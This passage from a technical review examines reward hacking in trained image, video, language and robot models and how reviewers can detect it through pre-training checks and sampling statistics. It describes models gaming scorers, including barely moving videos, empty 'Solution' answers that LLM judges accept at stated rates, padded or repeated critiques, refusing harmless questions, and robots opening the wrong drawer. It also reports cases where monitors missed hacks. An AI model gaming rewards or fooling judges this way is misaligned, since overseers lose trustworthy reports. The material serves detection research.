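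CLIP has other weaknesses as a scorer of drawings. *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores tuned on natural images transfer poorly to stylised ones, and that using them as rewards for SVG files leads to reward hacking. It instead uses a vision-language model to check six requirements written for each prompt.

Image generators can also exploit checklist rewards. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator, with a reward that combined predicted human preference and a checklist score. A language model broke each prompt into yes-or-no questions, a vision-language model answered them for every image, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The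 trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that this kind of reward encourages extra objects because they make the requested ideas easier to recognise.

Something similar may explain a 2023 result from Black and colleagues. Nearly all of their images of animals doing human activities became more like cartoons during training, although nobody had asked for cartoons. They suggest that simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to interpret, or that the generator may have defaulted to the most common style for such scenes, since pictures of animals playing chess are usually cartoons. Both explanations predict the same images, so looking at more of them would not show which is right, but replacing LLaVA with a scorer that interprets photographs as well as it interprets cartoons might.

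### Videos that barely move

A video generator can get high scores from some scorers by producing video with little movement. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains that existing rewards tend to favour sharp, stable video, which discourages movement. Measurements over a whole training run give stronger evidence of this than the cushion video in the previous section.

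Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained Wan2.1, an open video generator, against a fixed reward model. This scorer works on the generator's internal representation of a half-finished video, which saves the cost of producing the actual frames. They measured the results at three checkpoints:

| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
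| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Dynamic degree, the percentage of videos with substantial movement, fell by more than half while the reward rose. Image quality dropped only slightly, so a reviewer looking at single frames might have noticed little. Subject consistency, which measures whether the main subject keeps the same appearance, improved. A subject that doesn't move is easy to keep consistent, so anyone tracking only this measure would have thought the videos were getting better.

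The timing seems to vary. Elsewhere, Su and colleagues list a dynamic degree of 67.06 for a generator trained for 500 steps against a fixed reward model. In a run where the reward model kept learning but had fewer safeguards, it fell from 83.72 at step 350 to 16.67 at step 450. The team presents measurements and sample frames together, so the example doesn't show a viewer noticing something that couldn't be seen in the measurements. They note that the failure is hard to detect because it develops in half-finished videos that nobody looks at.

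*EgoForge* (2026) reports a direct test for this exploit. The researchers suspected that their reward might favour a shortcut, so they made a fake video that repeated a picture of the finished task in every frame. It scored 0.82 for visual match with the goal but only 0.21 for showing events in a plausible order. Its overall reward was 0.44, compared with a median of 0.68 for real attempts. The combined reward is therefore harder to exploit with a completely frozen video than the visual score alone. But a video that scores below the median can still outscore many weaker attempts, and a policy might learn to add just enough movement to score higher.

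In *Wan-R1* (2026), a video generator had to show an agent travelling through a maze, and Qwen2.5-VL judged whether the agent had solved it. The generator learned to show the agent moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores. A person watching casually could make the same mistake, because the error is only clear when the viewer traces the path against the walls. The researchers could check the path with programs, so they did not need a person to spot the error.

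### Empty answers

Language models that grade text can reward empty answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, a correct reference answer and the model's response, and checked whether the response agreed with the reference.

The first signs of trouble were in the training charts, where responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's behaviour moved sharply away from where it had started. When the team read the responses, they found phrases such as "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." with no solution after them. The judge consistently marked these as correct.

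Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such responses on a range of judges and found that the weakness was widespread but much worse in some judges than in others. On a set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" 69.2% of the time. A model whose real attempts pass less often than that can get more reward by answering "Solution" than by trying. GPT-4o accepted the same word 22.2% of the time, OpenAI's o1 1.6% and Claude 4 0.9%. LLaMA3-70B accepted a lone comma 79.7% of the time. Retraining a judge on 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences, all labelled as wrong, brought its error rate close to zero.

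### Too many critiques, and the same one again

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy was a judge that read two responses to a prompt, wrote critiques of them and chose which was better. A correct choice is weak evidence of good judgement, because guessing succeeds half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave flawed critiques in 26% of the cases where it chose the right response. The team therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled human-written ones.

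The training reward was at first recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce a huge number of critiques, since a longer list is more likely to include the human's points. The reward rose while performance on benchmarks got worse.

They switched to the F1 score, which also takes account of precision, the share of the model's points that match one of the human's:

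$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The model received the extra reward when $F_1$ exceeded 0.5. In long training runs, it began repeating identical critiques. An invented example shows how repetition could raise the score. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them along with two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and $F_1$ is 0.4, too low for the extra reward. If the model instead writes its good point six times and the scoring model counts every copy as a match, precision rises to 6/8 while recall stays at 1/2. $F_1$ is then 0.6, which is high enough for the reward.

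As the repetition set in, responses became extremely long and the reward for critiques rose, while the reward for picking the better response fell. Those changes would have raised suspicion without showing which trick the model was using, and Wang and colleagues needed to know that to fix it. Their fix was to tell the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

### Refusals, invented evidence and stock phrases

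Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, group the exploits of models that answer questions about images into three kinds:

- Decision hacking means making the choice that the reward favours, such as refusing to answer harmless questions.
- Evidence hacking means mentioning visual details to earn credit for them, whether or not they are in the image.
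- Reward-form hacking means giving the same high-scoring template whatever the question.

Most of the rewards in this study were simple rules and keyword checks rather than language models. The simplest one scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. After training with this reward, 42.6% of the smallest model's answers and 18.3% of the largest model's counted as reward hacking. Adding a comparison with reference answers lowered these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%.

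Adding a keyword-based reward for visual evidence raised the rate slightly at every model size, to 27.7% for the smallest model. On a different task, answering questions about charts, the team instead used a vision-language model to check the evidence, and the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether the check helps depends on how reliable it is. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the checker, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

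The researchers designed rewards that they expected models to exploit, and a larger model from the same family as the policy labelled the answers, so people did not find these cases by reading. The percentages depend on the larger model's judgement. The three categories are still useful to a human reader because each calls for a different check: whether the question deserved an answer, whether the details are in the image, and whether other questions got the same reply.

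### Exploits that need a comparison

Some of these exploits are obvious at a glance, while others look normal until the reviewer has something to compare them with. Ban and colleagues found both kinds when they went through 205 failures from their best early checkpoint. In one recurring pattern, the generator added unrequested, garbled writing, for instance on a napkin. In the other, it replaced a requested style with photorealism. For example, a prompt that asked for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's illustrator, produced something close to a photograph.

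An automatic judge had clearly preferred the untrained generator's image for 204 of 1,000 test prompts. That number is very close to 205, so the judge probably selected the failures and people then worked out what they had in common.

The team built a separate automatic check for each pattern. The check for garbled writing examines one image. The check for photorealism compares the image with one that the untrained generator made from the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from a single picture whether it is too realistic. If either check found a problem, the image lost any positive reward for predicted human preference. Overall results were about the same with these checks as without them. The new generator beat the untrained one in 63.5% of comparisons with the checks and 64.2% without them.

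The other exploits can be sorted in the same way, by how much a reviewer has to see:

| What the reviewer needs | Exploits |
|---|---|
| One sample and its prompt | Numbers written in the picture, images that dissolve into noise, extra limbs, empty answers, repeated critiques |
| One sample and a careful check | Wrong paths through a maze, invented details in an answer about a chart |
| The untrained model's output for the same prompt | Drift towards photorealism, mild over-saturation, simplified scenes |
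| Many samples | Loss of movement in videos, refusals of harmless questions |

A single still video or cautious refusal may suit its prompt. These outputs are a problem when they become too common, so a reviewer needs to know how often they occurred before training.

An exploit that is obvious late in training may be almost invisible early on. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call visual inspection unreliable, partly because images in the early stages of collapse differ only slightly from normal ones. Scores from other models may also barely change at first. When the team trained a generator on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4% at step 200, while the scores from two predictors of human preference had each dropped by less than 0.1%. By step 400, the CLIP score was up 7.3% and the other two were down 2.8% and 4.4%.

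Ba and colleagues propose measuring the share of images that improve on every scorer and the share that get worse on every scorer. This catches cases where a large gain on one scorer hides losses on the others. It works only if at least one scorer is sensitive to the flaw, and in Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of malformed and clean images, several scorers gave the malformed image the higher score about as often as the clean one.

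## Labelling rollouts before training to predict what will be exploited

Most of the exploits described so far were found during or after training. Some can be found earlier because the initial policy already produces them occasionally. If the scorer rates those rollouts highly, training will probably make them more common. Luo and colleagues used this idea to design a check that needs only rollouts from the initial policy, a label for how each one ended, and the scorer's ratings.

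### Opening the wrong drawer

In the drawer task mentioned earlier, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed rollout is a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, meaning the robot performed the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. The rest are "other failures", and in most of them the arm gets little done.

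The initial policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a scorer's rewards. In 512 test rollouts, it succeeded 88 times (17.2%), opened the wrong drawer 72 times (14.1%) and failed in other ways 352 times. Luo and colleagues then trained it with several different rewards, using 5,040 rollouts per run, and repeated the test.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
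|---|---|---|
| Robometer's probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rise in wrong-object failures in the last row is within the margin of error. All the runs use the same starting policy, cabinet layout and learning algorithm, so the difference must come from the reward. The recipe in the second row rewards predicted progress and treats the attempt as finished once Robometer's probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

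The simulator labelled every rollout from the positions of the drawers, so nobody had to notice the wrong drawer in a video. The hypothesis came from earlier work by Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer. They had trained a real arm to put a bowl on a table and found that RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm handled some other object. In that training, RoboReward produced 45 false positives and only 6 true positives, while Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives. Robometer's training had also included videos paired with the wrong instruction, with zero progress as the correct answer. A scorer can therefore pass a test for this failure on one task and still fail badly on another.

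### Why the usual checks passed

People commonly trust a scorer if it separates successes from failures and the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

Some evidence supports the first check. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a scorer's accuracy on unseen rollouts and the performance of policies trained on its scores. But they measured performance by success rate, so their comparison would not have shown a particular kind of failure becoming more common at the same time.

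Luo and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the scorer gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the initial policy's rollouts, but 0.539, barely better than guessing, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

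The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}}=w\,A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

$A_{\text{all}}$ compares successes with every failure, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares them only with wrong-object failures, and $A_{\text{other}}$ only with the other failures. The weight $w$ is the fraction of failures that involve the wrong object. Wrong-object failures make up 14.1% of all rollouts and failures of any kind make up 82.8%, so $w=14.1/82.8=0.17$. Against other failures Robometer's AUROC was 0.914, which gives

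$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850$$

The overall AUROC mostly reflects the easy failures. It would still have been about 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success.

Robometer's scores reflected whether a drawer had opened but hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named. Luo and colleagues showed this by scoring the same videos under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", videos of the arm opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60.

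The second check passed because the policy was getting better at the task, but training also turned some failures of other kinds into wrong-object failures. In a separate study, the team started from a policy that had already trained on learned rewards and compared each rollout before and after further training with Robometer. Across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, which a graph of the success rate would not show.

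### Why both outcomes grew

A standard description of reward training explains this pattern. The policy tries to earn reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its initial behaviour:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, KL measures how different the new policy's rollouts are from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is an exponential tilt of the initial policy:

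$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Each possible rollout $\tau$ keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. To get the new share of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, add up the probabilities of all the rollouts that end that way:

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}$$

$M_c$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the initial rollouts with outcome $c$, and $M$ is its average over all of them. When the penalty is large, the policy moves only a little, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. The formula then becomes

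$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average score for outcome $c$ and $\bar r$ is the average for all rollouts. Under this weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. It does not have to outscore success.

On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all rollouts 0.32, so other failures must have averaged about 0.18. With $\beta=1$, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, successes grow from 17.2% of rollouts to 17.2% × 1.32 = 22.7%, and wrong-object failures grow from 14.1% to 14.1% × 1.29 = 18.2%. Other failures shrink from 68.7% to 59.1%.

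*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same mathematics to language models to explain why training on human preferences can make chatbots more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, agreement grows if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them.

### The check in four steps

Applied before training, the rule becomes a short procedure:

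1. Run the initial policy and record its rollouts. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512.
2. Label each rollout as a success, as the particular failure under suspicion, or as another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the model that will provide the reward.
4. Compare the suspected failure's average score with the average for the rollouts it competes with. If it is higher, expect training to make that failure more common.

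For the drawer task, the check compares 0.61 for the wrong-object rollouts with 0.32 for all of the initial policy's rollouts, so it predicts more wrong-object failures. The comparison includes all the rollouts because the policy can learn to open the upper drawer in place of any of its other behaviors.

The fourth step takes more thought in the team's second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. In half of the demonstrations used to train the initial policy, the arm stacked the decoy. When the team swapped a red cube and a nearly red decoy, the policy mostly kept choosing the same position, so it was choosing by position rather than colour. A policy like that can stack the decoy more often only by stacking the target less often.

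Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The check therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20% of rollouts to 69%. Training on the simulator's record of success eliminated wrong stacks.

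With the cubes swapped, the target was in the favoured position. The check predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and they fell from 18% to zero. Wrong stacks had averaged 0.52 before training, and in most rollouts the arm had stacked nothing, so comparing wrong stacks with the average for all rollouts would probably have raised a false alarm. Anyone using this check needs some idea of which behaviours the policy can substitute for one another, which an average alone doesn't provide.

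A third test mixed nearly red decoys with blue ones, which Robometer could easily tell from the target. When applied to each colour separately, the formula predicted that the nearly red decoy would gain on the target. But the policy used one habit for both colours, and Robometer's scores favoured the target's position when pooled over both. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that the target would gain with both colours, and it did.

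### Taking away the reward for the wrong object

If a wrong-object failure scores well because something moved, one fix is to remove that movement from the frames before scoring them. After each rollout, the team put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, re-rendered the eight frames that Robometer receives, and scored those instead. The robot and the named objects stayed as they were in the original rollout. This method requires no labels and no retraining of the scorer.

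On these frames, wrong-object failures in the drawer task averaged 0.19, compared with 0.27 for all rollouts, so the check predicted that training would not make them more common. After training, success had risen by 14.1 points, about as much as with the simulator's reward. Wrong-object failures had risen by 1.9 points, which was within the margin of error. In the stacking task, all three training runs ended with no wrong stacks and at least 102 successes in 128 rollouts, compared with 24 before training.

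Two control experiments help show why this worked. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back left the problem in place, so the improvement did not come from the second rendering itself. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25. Another drawer had moved more than 1 mm in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so the rule gave no reward for nearly all of them.

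The repair requires a simulator that can restore the scene and knowledge of which objects should stay put. It would work poorly for a task like "take out the pot" if the robot first has to move a lid that the instruction doesn't mention. It also doesn't address failures that involve the right object, such as when the arm picks up a nut but never fits it in place.

### How far to trust the prediction

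The prediction was correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. These are some of them:

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing rollouts | Prediction | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | +10.9 |
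| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | +11.1 |
| Drawer, re-rendered frames | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | +1.9 |
| Stacking with the decoy in the favoured position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | +48.4 |
| The same stacking task, re-rendered frames | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | −20.3 |

If each prediction were a coin flip, all seven would be correct by chance only once in 128 tries. But the studies are not independent, because they share two tasks and a few starting policies, and most use Robometer in some form. Still, the predictions went in both directions, and moving the decoy alone reversed the result. Both facts are hard to explain without something like the proposed mechanism.

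The check predicts only the direction of a change. In the table, a gap of 0.07 between average scores preceded about the same increase as a gap of 0.29, partly because the rewards use different scales. The full formula is more accurate but still imperfect. For eight Robometer runs on the drawer task, it estimated increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. These estimates used the rise in reward during training to choose $\beta$, so nobody could have calculated them beforehand.

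The check also doesn't predict when an exploit will take over. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same initial policy can start reward hacking at very different times depending on the training prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts, and concludes that the initial policy alone is not enough to predict the onset. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues, who predict which outcomes will become more common under a given reward, but not how soon.

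Average scores can also mispredict which behaviour will spread when training optimises strongly for the score, which corresponds to a small $\beta$. Suppose two behaviours are equally common. One always scores 0.5, while the other scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1.65 and 1.17, so the second behaviour becomes rarer, as its lower average score suggests. With $\beta=0.1$, they are about 148 and 2,204, and the second behaviour grows to about 94% of rollouts. Shapira and colleagues warn that the same can happen in language models, where a few rare answers with extremely high scores can reverse the prediction.

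The team also ran a version of the drawer experiment with stronger optimization. The policy's network stayed fixed, and training only chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that the network turns into movements. This let training concentrate on a few high-scoring patterns. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so at this strength the exploit would have shown up in the success rate.

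### Results on a real robot

Luo and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a real robot arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each group below had 120 trials, and each trained group combined three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |
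| Trained with re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-object failures differ by 14.2 points between the second and third rows, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. The effect therefore carried over to the real arm, although its size is uncertain.

No simulator could label the outcomes on a real cabinet, so the team used distances. They counted a success when the middle drawer opened at least 6 cm, and a wrong-object failure when the task failed and the upper drawer moved more than 2 cm out from its marked starting point. They don't say who measured these distances or whether that person knew which policy was running. For the first three groups, they alternated the policies in random order, which protects against gradual changes in the equipment but not against a biased measurer. They ran the re-rendered group later.

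They then gave Robometer the videos of the initial policy's 120 real trials. Wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, successes 0.34 and all trials 0.10, so the check would have predicted an increase in wrong-object failures from real footage too. But only ten of those trials were wrong-object failures. The policies had also trained entirely in simulation, so the scores on real videos did not affect what they learned. The scores do show that Robometer makes the same mistake with a real camera, which matters for training on a physical robot.

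### What a person would have to do

In every simulated study, the simulator supplied the labels. Where no simulator record exists, Luo and colleagues propose that a person watch videos of the initial policy's rollouts and label them. The person would have to watch a few hundred short clips at most. However, we can't tell from the simulated results how well the check works when the viewer sometimes mislabels a clip.

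Human labellers would not need to judge precisely how far the upper drawer moved, because wrong-object failures increased whether the team required it to move 5 mm or 40 mm. But a single label per video would miss that some rollouts counted as successes had opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one. When the team counted every rollout that opened the upper drawer, the increase under Robometer was 15.7 points rather than 10.9.

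The bigger difficulty is that the labeller must already have the right category in mind. If someone had sorted the same 512 drawer rollouts only into successes and failures, the failures would have averaged about 0.25, below the overall average of 0.32. The check would have correctly predicted that total failures would fall, but it would not have shown that one kind of failure was about to become much more common.

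A category can also be missing because the behaviour doesn't exist yet. In the tilt formula, an outcome that the initial policy never produces has $p_0(c)=0$ and stays at zero however well it would score. The formula only reweights old rollouts, but real training changes the network and can create new behaviour. The NetHack agent that ate a hallucinogenic corpse to "find" the oracle is a likely example, because an untrained agent would almost never survive long enough to try it. Repeating the check on later checkpoints would help, but someone would have to watch the new rollouts to know what to label.

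Viewers can use the scores to find a category that nobody has named. In the study that began with a previously trained policy, Luo and colleagues took 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after training and ranked them by Robometer score. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the top 16.

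## Choosing which rollouts and samples to inspect

Sorting by score worked in the drawer study because Robometer tended to rate videos of the wrong drawer above real successes. Luo and colleagues found that a random success outscored a random wrong-object failure only about 37% of the time. With a new scorer, reviewers don't know in advance how an exploit will score or what it will look like, so they need to decide how many clips to watch and how to pick them.

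### How many clips to watch

Let $p$ be an exploit's prevalence, the share of rollouts or samples that contain it. A clip drawn at random lacks the exploit with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent clips all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

At 1% prevalence, 100 clips give a 63% chance. They contain one exploit on average, but some batches of 100 contain two or three and many contain none. To get a 95% chance, set $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 and solve for $n$:

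$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 299 clips at 1% prevalence and 2,995 at 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports the same numbers for safety tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every exploit. If the reviewer notices only a share $s$ of the exploits they are shown (the reviewer's sensitivity), $sp$ replaces $p$. With 70% sensitivity, the number of clips needed rises from 299 to 427.

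| Prevalence | Clips for a 95% chance, perfect reviewer | 70% sensitivity | 35% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 855 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 8,558 |

The last column is plausible. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model that read records of AI agents at work, without the grading system's own logs, missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The test used only 40 records and no human readers, so it is weak evidence of how well a person would do with video, but it is a reason to measure sensitivity instead of assuming it is high.

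### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a reviewer watches $n$ clips and finds nothing. The usual upper limit on prevalence is the value that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the limit is

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, finding no exploits in 100 clips is still consistent with a prevalence of up to about 3%, or 4.3% if the reviewer catches only 70% of exploits. Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

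The limit is not an estimate of the prevalence. After 299 clean clips, a prevalence of 0.5% is still plausible, because it would produce a clean result 22% of the time. Finding one exploit in 299 clips doesn't give a precise estimate either, since the standard exact 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 1.9%.

It takes far more clips to tell whether an exploit has become more common between two checkpoints than to discover that it exists. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Watching videos is therefore a poor way to track small changes in how often a rare exploit occurs.

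### Random, ranked and flagged clips

Watching fewer clips requires a better way of choosing them, and every selection rule has a blind spot.

| Selection rule | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Random | Rare exploits, unless the sample is large |
| Highest scores | Exploits with middling scores |
| Sudden jumps in score | Exploits that spread gradually |
| Disagreement between scorers | Exploits that fool all of them |
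| The same starting situations at every checkpoint | Exploits that need a different starting situation |
| A fixed number from each task or prompt type | Exploits tied to some other feature of the task |

A simple random sample gives a direct estimate of how common exploits are, so some random clips are worth including even when another selection rule finds them faster.

It makes sense to inspect high-scoring clips, since an exploit has to earn reward. Suppose exploits make up a fifth of the top-scoring 5% of rollouts and occur nowhere else. Overall prevalence is then 1%, so a random sample of all rollouts would need 299 clips for a 95% chance of including an exploit. A random sample of 14 clips from the top group has a $1-0.8^{14}$, or 96%, chance. The scorer already rated every rollout during training, so ranking them requires no extra scoring.

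The advantage can disappear when exploits score about the same as real successes. On the drawer task, RoboReward gave both successes and wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all rollouts. Sorting by score could still remove many ordinary failures. If it removed all of them, wrong-object failures would rise from 14% of the initial policy's rollouts to 45% of those left.

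That helps only because the policy was failing most of the time. Suppose a better policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts, fails in ordinary ways in 9% and exploits the scorer in 1%. Removing every ordinary failure raises the share of exploits only from 1% to 1.1%, and reduces the number of clips needed only from 299 to 272. The reviewer then has to find the exploits among real successes, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

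#### Jumps in the score

Reviewers can also use a sudden rise in reward to choose which outputs to read. In their study of rubric-based rewards, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a language-model judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and recorded when the policy began to exploit them. In nearly all the runs where the policy exploited a bias, its use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 training steps. A reviewer who read outputs from before and after that rise would have had a good chance of noticing the change.

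The exception was a bonus for a rigid three-part format, which was hard for the small policy to produce. The format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring outputs, so a reviewer waiting for a sudden jump could have missed it.

#### Disagreement between scorers

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, used automatic checks to choose which solutions people should read, because there were too many to read them all. In its more thorough version, a person reviewed a solution if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, if the agent had edited the test files, or if any of five language-model judges flagged it. The researchers thought it unlikely that many hacks had escaped all of these checks.

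That is plausible, but testing it means reading a random sample of the unflagged solutions, because the flagged ones can't show how many hacks were missed. If a careful reader found no hacks in 299 unflagged solutions, the rule of three would put the share of unflagged solutions that are hacks below about 1%.

This kind of selection would probably have failed on the drawer task, because Robometer and RoboReward were both fooled by the wrong drawer.

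### Following the same starting situations through training

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as where the objects in a scene start. If every checkpoint runs from the same seeds, a change between their videos is less likely to come from an easier or harder layout, but the reviewer sees only those layouts. In the cube-stacking task, training with Robometer made wrong stacks more common only when the decoy was in one position. A reviewer whose seeds all put the decoy in the other position would have seen wrong stacks disappear over training.

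Some exploits look normal until someone compares outputs from different points in training. Wang and colleagues had language-model monitors judge 16 evenly spaced training steps separately, using three samples from each. The monitors missed the reward hacking in three of six runs, and showing them the scores did not reduce the number of misses. Other automatic detectors, which could compare steps and choose what to read next, found it in all six.

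The researchers attribute the misses to the lack of comparison, but the small samples may also have contributed. If a fifth of outputs contain an exploit, three randomly chosen outputs have only a 49% chance of including at least one that does.

Looking only at the end of training can also make hacking seem to start later than it did. In one of the team's examples, a detector mainly compared the first and last steps and placed the start of the hacking at step 631, the last one. The reference answer, based on the planted bias, was step 116. Anyone who relied on the detector's answer would have treated hundreds of compromised checkpoints as clean.

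Wang and colleagues advise human reviewers to identify a suspected shortcut, measure how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints, and then look more closely where it becomes more common. For the humanoid run with 78 checkpoints, repeatedly halving the interval would take about seven rounds to find where an exploit began, as long as the exploit did not disappear again.

### Sampling by task or prompt

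Exploits often cluster in a few tasks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories, or records of complete attempts. The audit combined a search for warning signs, such as an unusually high reward for little work, with a review of each trajectory in context. It confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at the same task.

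Stratified sampling, which here means grouping clips by task type and sampling from each group, ensures that the reviewer sees every type. Suppose there are 20 types and an exploit appears in a fifth of the rollouts for one of them. Watching 14 clips of each type, 280 in all, gives a 96% chance of seeing it. If all the types are equally common, this is hardly better than random sampling, which needs 299 clips for about the same chance. But if the affected type makes up only 0.5% of rollouts, the exploit appears in 0.1% of all rollouts, and random sampling needs 2,995 clips while stratified sampling still needs 280.

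Each group then gets only a weak guarantee, since finding nothing in 14 clips of one type is still consistent with a prevalence of up to 19% within that type. An estimate of overall prevalence must also weight the groups by how common they are.

Reviewers of language model samples also have to decide how many answers to read for each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests. A single answer matched the majority verdict from 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers matched it for 95%. Reading several answers to a prompt helps establish how the model usually handles it. But if the reviewer is looking for new exploits and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, reading one answer to each of many prompts is usually a better use of time.

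### When the clips are not a fair sample

The formulas above assume independent clips, and repeats from one seed or prompt often turn out alike. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

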